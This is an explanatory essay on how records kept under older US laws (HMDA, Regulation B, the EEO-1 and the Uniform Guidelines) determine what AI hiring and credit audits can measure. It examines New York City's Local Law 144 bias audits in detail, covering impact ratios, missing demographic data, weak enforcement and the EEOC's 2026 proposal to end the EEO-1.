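# How Existing Data Infrastructure Decides What AI Oversight Measures

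## How records kept for older laws end up in AI audits

An AI audit assesses an AI system against stated criteria. The system's developer, the organisation that uses it, or an outsider may carry out the audit. Many audits use compliance data, meaning records that an organisation keeps or files because a law requires it, such as workforce reports or mortgage application records. Most of those laws are older than the AI systems, and the people who designed the forms had other problems in mind. How far these records determine which harms AI oversight measures, and how far politics does, is an open question in hiring, credit, content moderation, driverless cars, chatbots and frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability).

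Suppose an American bank uses one model to decide mortgage applications and another to decide credit card applications, and wants to know whether either model turns away Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. For mortgages, it can look up each applicant's race, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA), as Congress later amended it, requires lenders to record it. For credit cards, it usually has no such record, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally bars lenders from asking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes federal rules on lending, states in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* that a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, sex, religion, skin colour or national origin. Exceptions include loans secured on the applicant's home and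 "self-tests", in which a lender asks in order to check its own compliance and the applicant may decline to answer.

Race, like sex, age and disability, is a protected characteristic, a trait on which discrimination law forbids organisations to base decisions. The bank in the example is looking for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A rule that favours long credit histories could have that effect even though it doesn't mention race. Where nobody has recorded the trait, an auditor may use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In the United States, the usual proxy for race combines surname and address, and it misclassifies some people. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) recounts that when regulators used this proxy to compensate minority borrowers for overpriced car loans, some white borrowers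 also received cheques.

An auditor also needs a denominator, the number of uses or opportunities, to interpret a count of harms. Two hundred rejected applicants could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how many people applied.

Even a sound rate does not measure harm directly. *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessments by the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes harms from "impacts", which assessors define so that they can measure them. In a hiring algorithm, unequal error rates for men and women are an impact, while the harm is being unfairly excluded from the job. The study also points out that a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers specified. Accurate face recognition may still deter people from gathering in public, an effect that accuracy figures do not measure.

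### What an existing record leaves out

Existing records fix what an auditor can measure in four ways.

- The form has a fixed set of categories. The EEO-1, the yearly federal form on which larger private employers count employees by job category, race or ethnicity, and sex, offered only "male" and "female" when Bogen and colleagues described it in 2020, so nobody could use it to count nonbinary workers.
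- Only certain events trigger a record. Under the CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, a mortgage lender records a request for preapproval only if it denies the request, approves it without the applicant taking up the offer, or goes on to make a home purchase loan. A person who withdraws the request leaves no entry.
- The law covers some organisations and not others. Large employers had to file workforce statistics, but the job boards and social networks that steer people towards vacancies rarely had clear guidance on whether to record their users' race or sex at all.
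- Small organisations fall below a reporting threshold. The CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2015) exempted lenders that had not made at least 25 ordinary mortgage loans, or opened at least 100 home-secured credit lines, in each of the two preceding years.

Some of these gaps are harder to notice than others. People who fit the categories badly are still in the data, under the wrong heading or "unknown", so an analyst who looks may find them. But people whose cases never triggered a record are missing from both the count of harms and the denominator. For example, if a lender talks weaker candidates out of applying, its denial rate falls, and an audit of recorded applications will show an improvement.

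### Why auditors and lawmakers reuse old records

The most obvious reason AI audits use records kept for older laws is that existing data is cheaper and easier to get than new data. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that cost-benefit analysis relies on whatever cost information is easy to gather, even though it passes for an objective procedure. An analysis of a new overpass, for example, includes how much traffic it will move because those figures are easy to gather. AI auditors also rely on the data they can get, and they have less access to it. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 audit tools, and found that auditors struggled to obtain good, uncompromised data. Outside auditors can't ask a colleague for data as internal auditors can, and often have only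 what the company has published or filed, so compliance data is more valuable to them.

Old records can also be compared across organisations and from year to year. The Federal Reserve Board, then in charge of Regulation B, used this argument in 2003 when it refused to let lenders voluntarily collect race data for loans other than mortgages. According to Bogen and colleagues, it reasoned that voluntary collection would produce incomplete data in inconsistent formats, which could not be used to compare creditors. It also feared that recording race would encourage discrimination. A new category, even a better one, is similarly unsuited to comparison in its first years because there is no other data to compare it with.

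Legal recognition is another reason audits use these records. Under CFPB commentary on Regulation B, a lender that collects race data under the HMDA rules also meets Regulation B's own monitoring requirement for home loans. In employment, federal guidelines set out how to evaluate a selection test for adverse impact by race, sex or ethnicity. An auditor who follows them produces a figure that regulators already know how to read, and doesn't have to defend a new measure before discussing the result.

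Existing expertise also shapes what audits measure. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools, mostly software for comparing a model's results between groups, while only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. In their own catalogue of 390 tools, 45 were for discovering harms, and the field has many more tools for measuring harms that someone has already identified.

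### Merry on "data inertia"

The most developed account of this process comes from outside AI. For *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry spent six years following the officials, statisticians and activists who build international indicators of violence against women, human trafficking and compliance with human rights treaties. She found that organisations that can't afford new surveys have to look for existing data to use as proxies, such as government censuses or private data on electricity consumption. These proxies may not match what the organisation set out to count. She calls this "data inertia", meaning that "existing data determine what an indicator can measure".

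Merry also describes "expertise inertia", in which the people who worked on the last measurement scheme have the most say in the next. This happens because new schemes generally build on earlier ones, and adapting an earlier scheme takes training. At a meeting in Geneva in 2009, she watched about twenty participants work out how to measure violence against women. The representatives of Italy, Canada and the United States could explain how such surveys had gone at home, while participants from poorer countries that had never run one lacked comparable authority.

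Her best illustration of the consequences is a pair of studies of roughly the same problem, done at about the same time. In New York City, fourteen survivors of domestic violence interviewed seventy-five others about the family courts. The women described losing custody to the men who had beaten them, being unsafe in court buildings, and dealing with unprofessional judges and lawyers. The UN human rights office was drafting indicators of how well legal systems treat such women. It proposed to count the share of formal investigations of law enforcement officials that ended in discipline or prosecution, and the share of new police, health and teaching recruits who had completed a course on violence against women. Any country could in principle report those figures, and they allowed comparisons that the New York study did not, but none of them would have shown that a woman had lost custody.

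*Exposing Indicators' Fragility* (Boggio, 2020) quotes Merry's view that "the technical is always political", and the choice of denominator is one of her examples. A rate of domestic violence depends on whether the statistician divides by all women, married women or women who have ever had a partner. Merry also found that indicators take two or three decades to settle, after which critics often manage only to add a variable.

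Berman and Hirschman (2018), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, a review of Merry's book and seven others, note that the experts in Merry's book had little capacity to collect new data, and suggest that algorithms in finance and employment may be in the opposite situation, a "data avalanche". AI companies hold enormous quantities of data, which probably weakens data inertia for whatever a system logs in the ordinary course of business, but leaves it intact for facts about people that the company has no commercial reason, or no permission, to ask for. A card issuer, for example, may hold years of transactions for every customer and still have no record of anyone's race.

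### Race and sex data in credit, employment and health care

Much research on fair machine learning assumes that the modeller knows each person's race and sex. Bogen and colleagues examined when American companies actually had that information, comparing three sectors as they stood in 2020.

The rules for credit required mortgage lenders to collect the data but largely barred other consumer lenders from doing so. The authors saw no obvious present-day reason for the difference and attributed it to the separate histories of the two laws.

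In employment, collecting demographic data was routine. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required employers to keep records relevant to whether they were discriminating, and private employers with 100 or more employees filed the EEO-1 report. By 2017, nearly 70,000 employers were filing reports covering more than 50 million employees. Bogen and colleagues found little objection to the practice and suggest this may be because the law behind it was so clear.

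In health care, hospitals began recording patients' race in the 1960s to show that they did not segregate. In 2003, the Institute of Medicine reported that wide racial gaps in health persisted, and that providers could not find or fix them without data on race, ethnicity and language. Insurers and care providers then started collecting this data voluntarily. Many insurers had believed that the law forbade it, but legal analysis showed that it did not. Most patients declined to answer, so insurers estimated the missing data from names and addresses.

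Technology platforms had no such tradition, and the easiest course for them was to collect no data that might reveal an awkward disparity. LinkedIn was an exception that bears directly on Merry's argument. It adjusted its recruiter search so that each page of results reflected the proportion of women among the matching candidates. To do this, it relied on inferring users' gender, which it was already doing to sell advertising rather than to comply with any law.

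The study does not show that collecting the data made outcomes fairer, a limit its authors acknowledge. Mortgage lending to minority communities rose after race data entered the HMDA records in the early 1990s, but the data may only have documented a change already under way. The study adequately supports the narrower finding that the ability to test for racial disparity depended heavily on the sector, and that the strength of the case for testing does not explain the pattern.

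### The rival explanation

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that legislators and lobbies first decide which harms matter, and data collection follows. Merry herself remarks that "countries count what they care about". The US census records race but not religion, and Denmark does not count race. On this view, an auditor who finds no race field in a credit card file is seeing the result of somebody's decision.

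The history of American credit data gives this account a good deal of support. HMDA at first required only geographic data on lending. Regulators found the reported data insufficient to demonstrate discrimination and called for more, including data on rejected applications and loan pricing. For other consumer credit, the Federal Reserve Board proposed in 1995 to let lenders record race voluntarily. Banks objected to the cost and warned that the question might deter minority applicants, and the Board left the matter to Congress. But when Congress ordered a study of credit scores and discrimination, the Board obtained the missing data, at considerable expense, by joining Social Security records to a national sample of credit files. It produced the study in 2007.

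On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the agency adopted the rule as first proposed, despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. A second rule, on May 1, removed pricing and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Two organisations sued over the April rule in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are challenging in court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

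Campaigners can also start from a harm and look for a way to measure it. *The Politics of Measurement and Action* describes how advocates made severe complications of childbirth visible by counting units of transfused blood, and argues that they chose this measure to prompt action.

The two accounts are hard to separate because every old record began as a political victory or compromise. Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2015) write in *The Local-Global Life of Indicators* that indicators influence governance, which in turn influences what goes into them. The accounts make different predictions only where today's priorities differ from those of the people who designed the form. If the data account is right, measurement should stay close to the old categories after lawmakers' priorities change, whereas under the rival account the records should change soon afterward.

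A good test is therefore a new harm that has no established record but strong political support for addressing it. If lawmakers create a record that fits the harm within a year or two, and auditors use it, that would favour the rival account. If the new law instead directs auditors to the nearest existing form, and the audits miss the part of the harm that caused the outcry, that would favour the data account.

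It is just as useful to study the opposite case, in which a harm is still well recorded but efforts to address it have lost political support. Mortgage lenders still record race, although the federal regulator has dropped the disparate-impact test under the credit law. If lenders keep checking their models for racial gaps mainly because they have the data, then the records have some influence apart from the law, whereas if they stop, the law was the reason for the checks. State rules such as New Jersey's complicate this comparison, since a lender may keep testing to comply with them.

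Mortgages and credit cards can also be compared, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids racial discrimination in both. Because the basic prohibition is the same, a difference in how well anyone can audit mortgage and credit card models must come largely from the records. The comparison cannot explain why the records differ, but the bankers' letters of 1995 are part of the reason.

Finally, rule-makers often give written reasons for their decisions. If an agency says it dropped a category because it lacked data, that is direct evidence that available data shaped the rule. But the stated reason may be an excuse. Berman and Hirschman report the sceptics' point that numbers may merely justify decisions officials would have made anyway, and missing numbers can serve the same purpose. A lobby that dislikes a measurement can claim that the data do not exist. One check is whether anyone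 in a similar position collected them.

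## Hiring audits in New York City and the federal workforce categories

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the rules, began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The city took the audits' race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a report that large employers have filed with the federal government since 1966, and the method from 1978 federal guidelines on selecting employees.

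### The law step by step

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or employees up for promotion. The program must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore doesn't cover a company that gives the score no more weight than an interview, even if it covers a competitor that uses the same program.

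An employer that wants to use a covered tool for a job based in the city has to do the following.

1. Commission an audit from someone independent. The auditor must not have helped to build or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers, the city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for it.
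2. Give the auditor records of the tool's past use. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the group's impact ratio.
3. Publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.
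4. Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use such a tool and what the tool assesses.
5. Repeat the audit every year.

The law does not require the employer to act on the results. The employer may keep using a tool with poor ratios, although other discrimination law still applies.

Some tools score candidates and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Few employers set their cut-off at the median. If a company interviews only the top 5% of applicants, nearly everyone in that 5% could be a man even though half the men and half the women scored above the median, which gives a perfect ratio between their scoring rates.

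The audit also leaves out the early stages of recruitment. DCWP defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so software that searches a bank of CVs or decides whom to invite to apply needs no audit. The audit therefore does not count people who never saw the vacancy because of such software.

### What the city took from federal employment law

DCWP defines a race or sex "category" as one that employers must report on the EEO-1, and cites the federal regulation that requires the report, but its definitions do not list the categories. The rule's worked examples use two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations of the two, so an audit of one tool can contain 23 impact ratios. Like the EEO-1, the rule has no category for nonbinary people, age or disability.

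The EEO-1 covers only employees, whom companies sort into ten broad job categories, as Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Because the form excludes rejected applicants, a company could complete it accurately every year without knowing the race of any of them. Without that information, the company cannot calculate selection rates by race.

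Employers keep the applicant records under a different set of rules, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, and other federal agencies apply these Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), they require employers to keep records that allow their selection procedures to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises its members that this duty is separate from the EEO-1. New York's audits therefore take the names of the groups from the EEO-1 and depend on the Guidelines for data about applicants.

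The Guidelines also contain the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, giving an impact ratio below 0.8, federal agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a substantially worse outcome for one group. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not establish whether discrimination occurred. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but sets no threshold, so anyone who checks a published audit against 0.8 is applying the federal convention.

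If a comparison of rates shows that an employer's procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines require the employer to show that the procedure is related to the job. They also explain how to do this, a process called validation. DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the Guidelines' section on adverse impact, but its audits do not require validation. The audits therefore cannot be used to distinguish a good tool from a useless one, because a program that picked applicants at random would also have ratios close to 1 if there were enough applicants.

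### How unknown applicants change the ratio

Applicants do not always disclose their race or sex, and DCWP's rule excludes those who do not from the impact ratio calculation, which can affect the result. Suppose 100 people from group A apply for a job and the tool selects 50, a selection rate of 0.5. Another 100 from group B apply and it selects 40, a rate of 0.4. B's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

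If there are 50 more applicants whose group is unknown, and all of them belong to B, then B has 150 applicants, of whom between 40 and 90 were selected.

| The 50 unknown applicants | B's applicants | B's selected | B's selection rate | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as under the city's rule | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All in B, all rejected | 150 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All in B, all selected | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

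If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and the group of another x applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x). Dividing both by the rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio. In the last row of the table, B's selection rate is higher than A's, so under the city's definition B's ratio would become 1 and A's would fall to 0.83.

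These bounds hold A's rate at 0.5. Allowing for the possibility that some of the unknown applicants belong to A widens the range slightly, to between 0.52 and 1.3. An auditor could narrow the range, because the employer normally knows whether the tool selected the unknown applicants, even without knowing their race. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants, and A's rate is still 0.5, B's ratio must lie between 0.62 and 1.

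DCWP's worked example has the same weakness. Its imaginary tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. A note under the tables lists 250 more people whose sex or race is unknown. If the race of all 250 is unknown, the same method gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27 for Black applicants. For Native Americans and Alaska Natives, of whom there are only 41, the ratio is between 0.12 and 1.78.

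DCWP does not allow auditors to fill in missing demographic data with "imputed or inferred data", such as race estimated from surname and address. This avoids the errors of such proxies but leaves out all applicants whose demographic category is unknown. If there is too little data for a statistically significant audit, the city allows the use of other employers' records or "test data", meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool.

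### The 116 published audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the results. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public collection, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors and copied the figures from PDFs and web pages into one dataset. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit.

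Demographic data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several, applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women alone.

Gerchick and colleagues then calculated bounds like those in the table above for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were unknown. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower bound was below 0.8. This assumes all unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being considered, which they accept is unlikely. They also tried a milder assumption, that unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example above, that would put 25 of the 50 in group B, and B's ratio could fall no lower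 than 0.64. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios have a lower bound below 0.8. They doubt this version too, since earlier research suggests that people who withhold their race are not a typical sample of applicants.

Both percentages measure how many of the published ratios could hide a failure of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools disadvantage a group. The large difference between them comes entirely from a guess about people for whom there are no data. Getting more applicants to answer the question would help more than refining the bounds in determining whether a particular tool is biased.

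Even with complete demographic data, many of the audits would reveal little about the employer that published them. DCWP allows several employers to pool their records, including records for different kinds of job, as long as each one that has used the tool contributes some. Pooling has a reasonable purpose, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. But an employer that supplied 1% of the Black applicants in a pool could reject every one of them and lower the pooled selection rate for Black applicants by no more than about 1%. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of tools sold by the vendor HireVue, and some of these audits appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses.

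About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. DCWP requires the summary to explain where test data came from and why the auditor used them, but has set no other standards for them. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such results do not show how the tool treats real applicants, though they can satisfy an obligation to publish impact ratios.

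Auditors also disagreed about the formula. By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the most selected group is in the denominator. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because of how one auditor combined results. Borrowing an established measure was supposed to make audits comparable, but in New York comparability was imperfect from the start.

Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of the influence of "any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by this auditor that recorded a failure.

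### Groups below 2% of the data

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP added this exception in its final rule, after a second round of public comments.

There is a good statistical argument for it, which DCWP's worked example illustrates. Only one of the example's 23 impact ratios is below 0.8, the one for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A figure that one person can change this much is weak evidence, and publishing it could embarrass an employer for no good reason.

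The same women are under 1% of the applicants in the example, so an auditor could omit their ratio, and every remaining ratio would be above 0.8. Repeating the omission every year would keep a real, lasting bias against a small group out of the reported ratios. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that reports left out 20% of impact ratios under this exception, most of them for Indigenous groups. The rule requires the auditor to justify the omission and to publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can still calculate the ratio themselves. Combining several years of data would be better than omitting the ratio, because the problem is the small number of people in the group rather than the category.

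The EEO-1 has separate categories for Native Hawaiians and Other Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives, so an audit can in principle measure each group separately. But a typical applicant pool has too few people in either group for the method taken from the Guidelines to produce a stable result.

### Why so few audits can be found

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of this software falls outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

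Wright and colleagues had already looked for audit reports in October and November 2023, during the law's first months. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample of 391 employers consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results reflect professional jobs better than jobs in shops or warehouses. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

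The missing reports do not show that most employers were breaking the law. An employer whose report investigators cannot find may not use any such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover the tool it uses, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, have an audit it has chosen not to publish, or have posted the report somewhere obscure. Investigators cannot distinguish these cases from outside, so they can count employers that comply but not those that do not. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so a compliance rate cannot be calculated.

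When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer explained that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish unfavourable results. Its fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for the plaintiff. In a companion study of the audit industry, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

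The published results look much better than that. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The 53% that Gerchick and colleagues reported is more consistent with this than it seems, because it is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many ratios. The nine low ratios could come from as many as nine of the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study. But if employers with bad results tend not to publish, both studies understate the problem, and more careful analysis of the published audits cannot correct for it.

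Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of the public comments on the draft rules, which concluded that industry lobbying also shaped the law's scope, including its definition of a covered tool and its omission of traits other than race and sex. This supports the rival account, in which politics decides what oversight measures. The omission is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts, since the traits that industry wanted to leave out were also missing from the EEO-1. The definition of a covered tool is stronger evidence because it was not taken from any federal form. By letting employers decide how much weight they give to a score, the definition probably left more hiring decisions unexamined than any of the borrowed categories did.

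### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

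DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under this law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement and in how regulators judge auditors' work. No authority has ruled on the 17 possible violations, but the gap between the two counts suggests that DCWP was checking whether a document existed more than whether its contents met the rule. DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it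 could have done both.

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so DCWP checked employers whose audits outsiders had already found. Employers that published nothing were not on those lists, and DCWP had no register of its own for finding them.

Otherwise DCWP relied on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were complying. Rejected candidates also rarely know that a program made the decision, let alone that the employer should have published an audit of the program.

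DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised reforms should therefore improve the audits that employers publish without making it clearer how many go unpublished.

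### The EEOC's proposal to end the EEO-1

The federal sources of New York's audits are now in doubt. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 for a proposal to end the EEO-1. The proposal, published two days later (EEOC, 2026), would also abolish five related reports, EEO-2 to EEO-6, and the recordkeeping duties for all six.

The EEOC argues that the reports are inconsistent with equal employment opportunity law. IFEBP's *EEOC Proposes Rescission of Annual Data Reporting; Comments Requested* (2026), a summary from an employee-benefits organisation, lists further reasons, including that the reports may raise constitutional concerns and that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, does not oblige the agency to require them. The agency also considers the burden out of proportion to the benefit. According to National Law Review, it cites an estimate that the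 reports take employers 5.2 million hours and cost them about $273 million a year. Divided among the nearly 70,000 employers that filed in 2017, the cost would come to about $3,900 each.

The more fundamental argument is that collecting the data does harm. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said the requirement "may promote racial stereotyping at work" and encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). On this view, a company that must report its workforce by race every year will be tempted to hire by race to improve the figures. The Federal Reserve Board had a similar fear about lenders in 2003.

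Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal, which she described as a choice to "turn back time to a period before the civil rights movement". Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups object that the agency will lose a way to detect patterns that no single complaint reveals. The EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, and it has used the reports to set priorities and inform some investigations.

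The two sides disagree partly over the factual question of whether reporting makes employers discriminate in favour of minorities, against them, or neither. The EEO-1 cannot settle this because it has no data on applicants. A rise in the number of Black managers at a company could reflect fairer hiring, unlawful preference or a change in who applied.

The EEOC is handling the Uniform Guidelines separately, in two parts. National Law Review reports that the agency planned to withdraw the interpretive part, which contains the four-fifths rule and the advice on validation, through a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The part that requires employers to keep applicant records was at an earlier stage, and the agency would first have to publish a proposal and invite comments.

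The EEOC scheduled a hearing on the EEO-1 proposal for August 11 and set a written comment deadline of August 24, according to CWC's *Comments On Proposed EEO-1 Rescission Due August 24, 2026* (2026). By late October, it had sent the withdrawal of the Guidelines to the White House for review, the last step before publication, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency does not appear to have formally repealed either the EEO-1 or the Guidelines by early December 2026, so the existing duties still apply.

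These events are some of the best support for the rival account. An administration with different priorities took office in January 2025, and within eighteen months the agency had voted to abolish the EEO-1. If data decided priorities, sixty years of reports should have protected the form better. But the form had lasted through ten Republican and Democratic administrations, some with little enthusiasm for civil rights enforcement. Inertia seems to have been enough to preserve it while nobody in power was determined to remove it.

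### What the city's rule would require after a repeal

New York City wanted more scrutiny of hiring, but its law defines its categories by reference to a federal form. The federal government is moving towards less scrutiny, and a federal repeal could affect the city's law without a vote in New York.

If the EEOC withdraws the Uniform Guidelines, auditors in New York will still have to calculate the impact ratio by dividing one selection rate by another, because DCWP wrote that formula into its own rule. DCWP mentions the Guidelines only in the rule's introductory statement, to explain that the calculations are consistent with them. Auditors may find it harder to explain the result, since the agency that made 0.8 a familiar threshold will no longer endorse it. However, the Labor Department has its own copy of the Guidelines, and the EEOC has said that its withdrawal would not affect how other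 agencies interpret them. The Title VII statute also prohibits disparate impact, so rejected applicants could still sue and courts might still look at the four-fifths rule.

The categories are less secure. DCWP's rule defines a category as one "required to be reported by employers" on the EEO-1. Read literally, this definition would leave no categories once employers no longer had to report them. An employer would still need an independent auditor, a published summary and a notice to candidates, but the summary would have no groups to compare. A company with poor results would have a strong incentive to argue for this reading.

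A court could instead hold that the city adopted the categories as they stood when it made the rule in 2023. This seems the better reading, because the rule requires separate calculations by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and its examples list the categories. Those provisions would be pointless if the definition of a category were empty. The city could remove the doubt by listing the categories in its own text, and could then add others.

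But a list would not supply the data. The greater threat to New York's audits is the proposal to end the record-keeping duty in the Guidelines, because that duty covers applicants and the EEO-1 does not. Some employers would probably keep collecting the information. National Law Review advises them to do so because they may need it to defend themselves in court, but recommends analysing it under attorney-client privilege, which would keep their findings from the public. Other employers might stop asking applicants about race and sex, and would soon have no usable historical data for an audit. DCWP already tells employers without enough demographic data that they may use test data instead.

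## Age and disability, which hiring audits leave out

US law bars employers from discriminating against people aged 40 or over, or against qualified people with disabilities, but New York City requires hiring audits to cover only race and sex. The EEO-1 report covers neither age nor disability, and the Uniform Guidelines do not apply to discrimination on either ground. An employer could comply with both and still have no data on its applicants' ages or disabilities.

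The law limits the records employers have of applicants' disabilities. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 generally bars employers from asking about a disability before making a job offer, although they may ask whether an applicant can do a particular task. The ban makes it harder for employers to reject people because of hidden conditions. Federal contractors are the main exception. Since 2014, the Labor Department has required them to invite applicants to fill in a voluntary form about whether they have a disability. Applicants can answer yes, answer no or decline to answer, and they don't name the disability. In July 2025, the department proposed dropping the requirement, which would leave contractors with little reason to keep asking.

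Age is easier to establish than disability. Federal law does not ban employers outright from asking applicants their age, and many CVs give a graduation year that can be used to estimate it. Employers must also record their employees' dates of birth. But they usually collect these after hiring, so a company may not have the ages of the applicants it rejected, which it needs to calculate selection rates by age. Connecticut and Colorado restrict questions about age and graduation dates on initial applications, which protects older applicants but also makes it harder to check how employers treat them.

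### Why a single ratio works badly for disability

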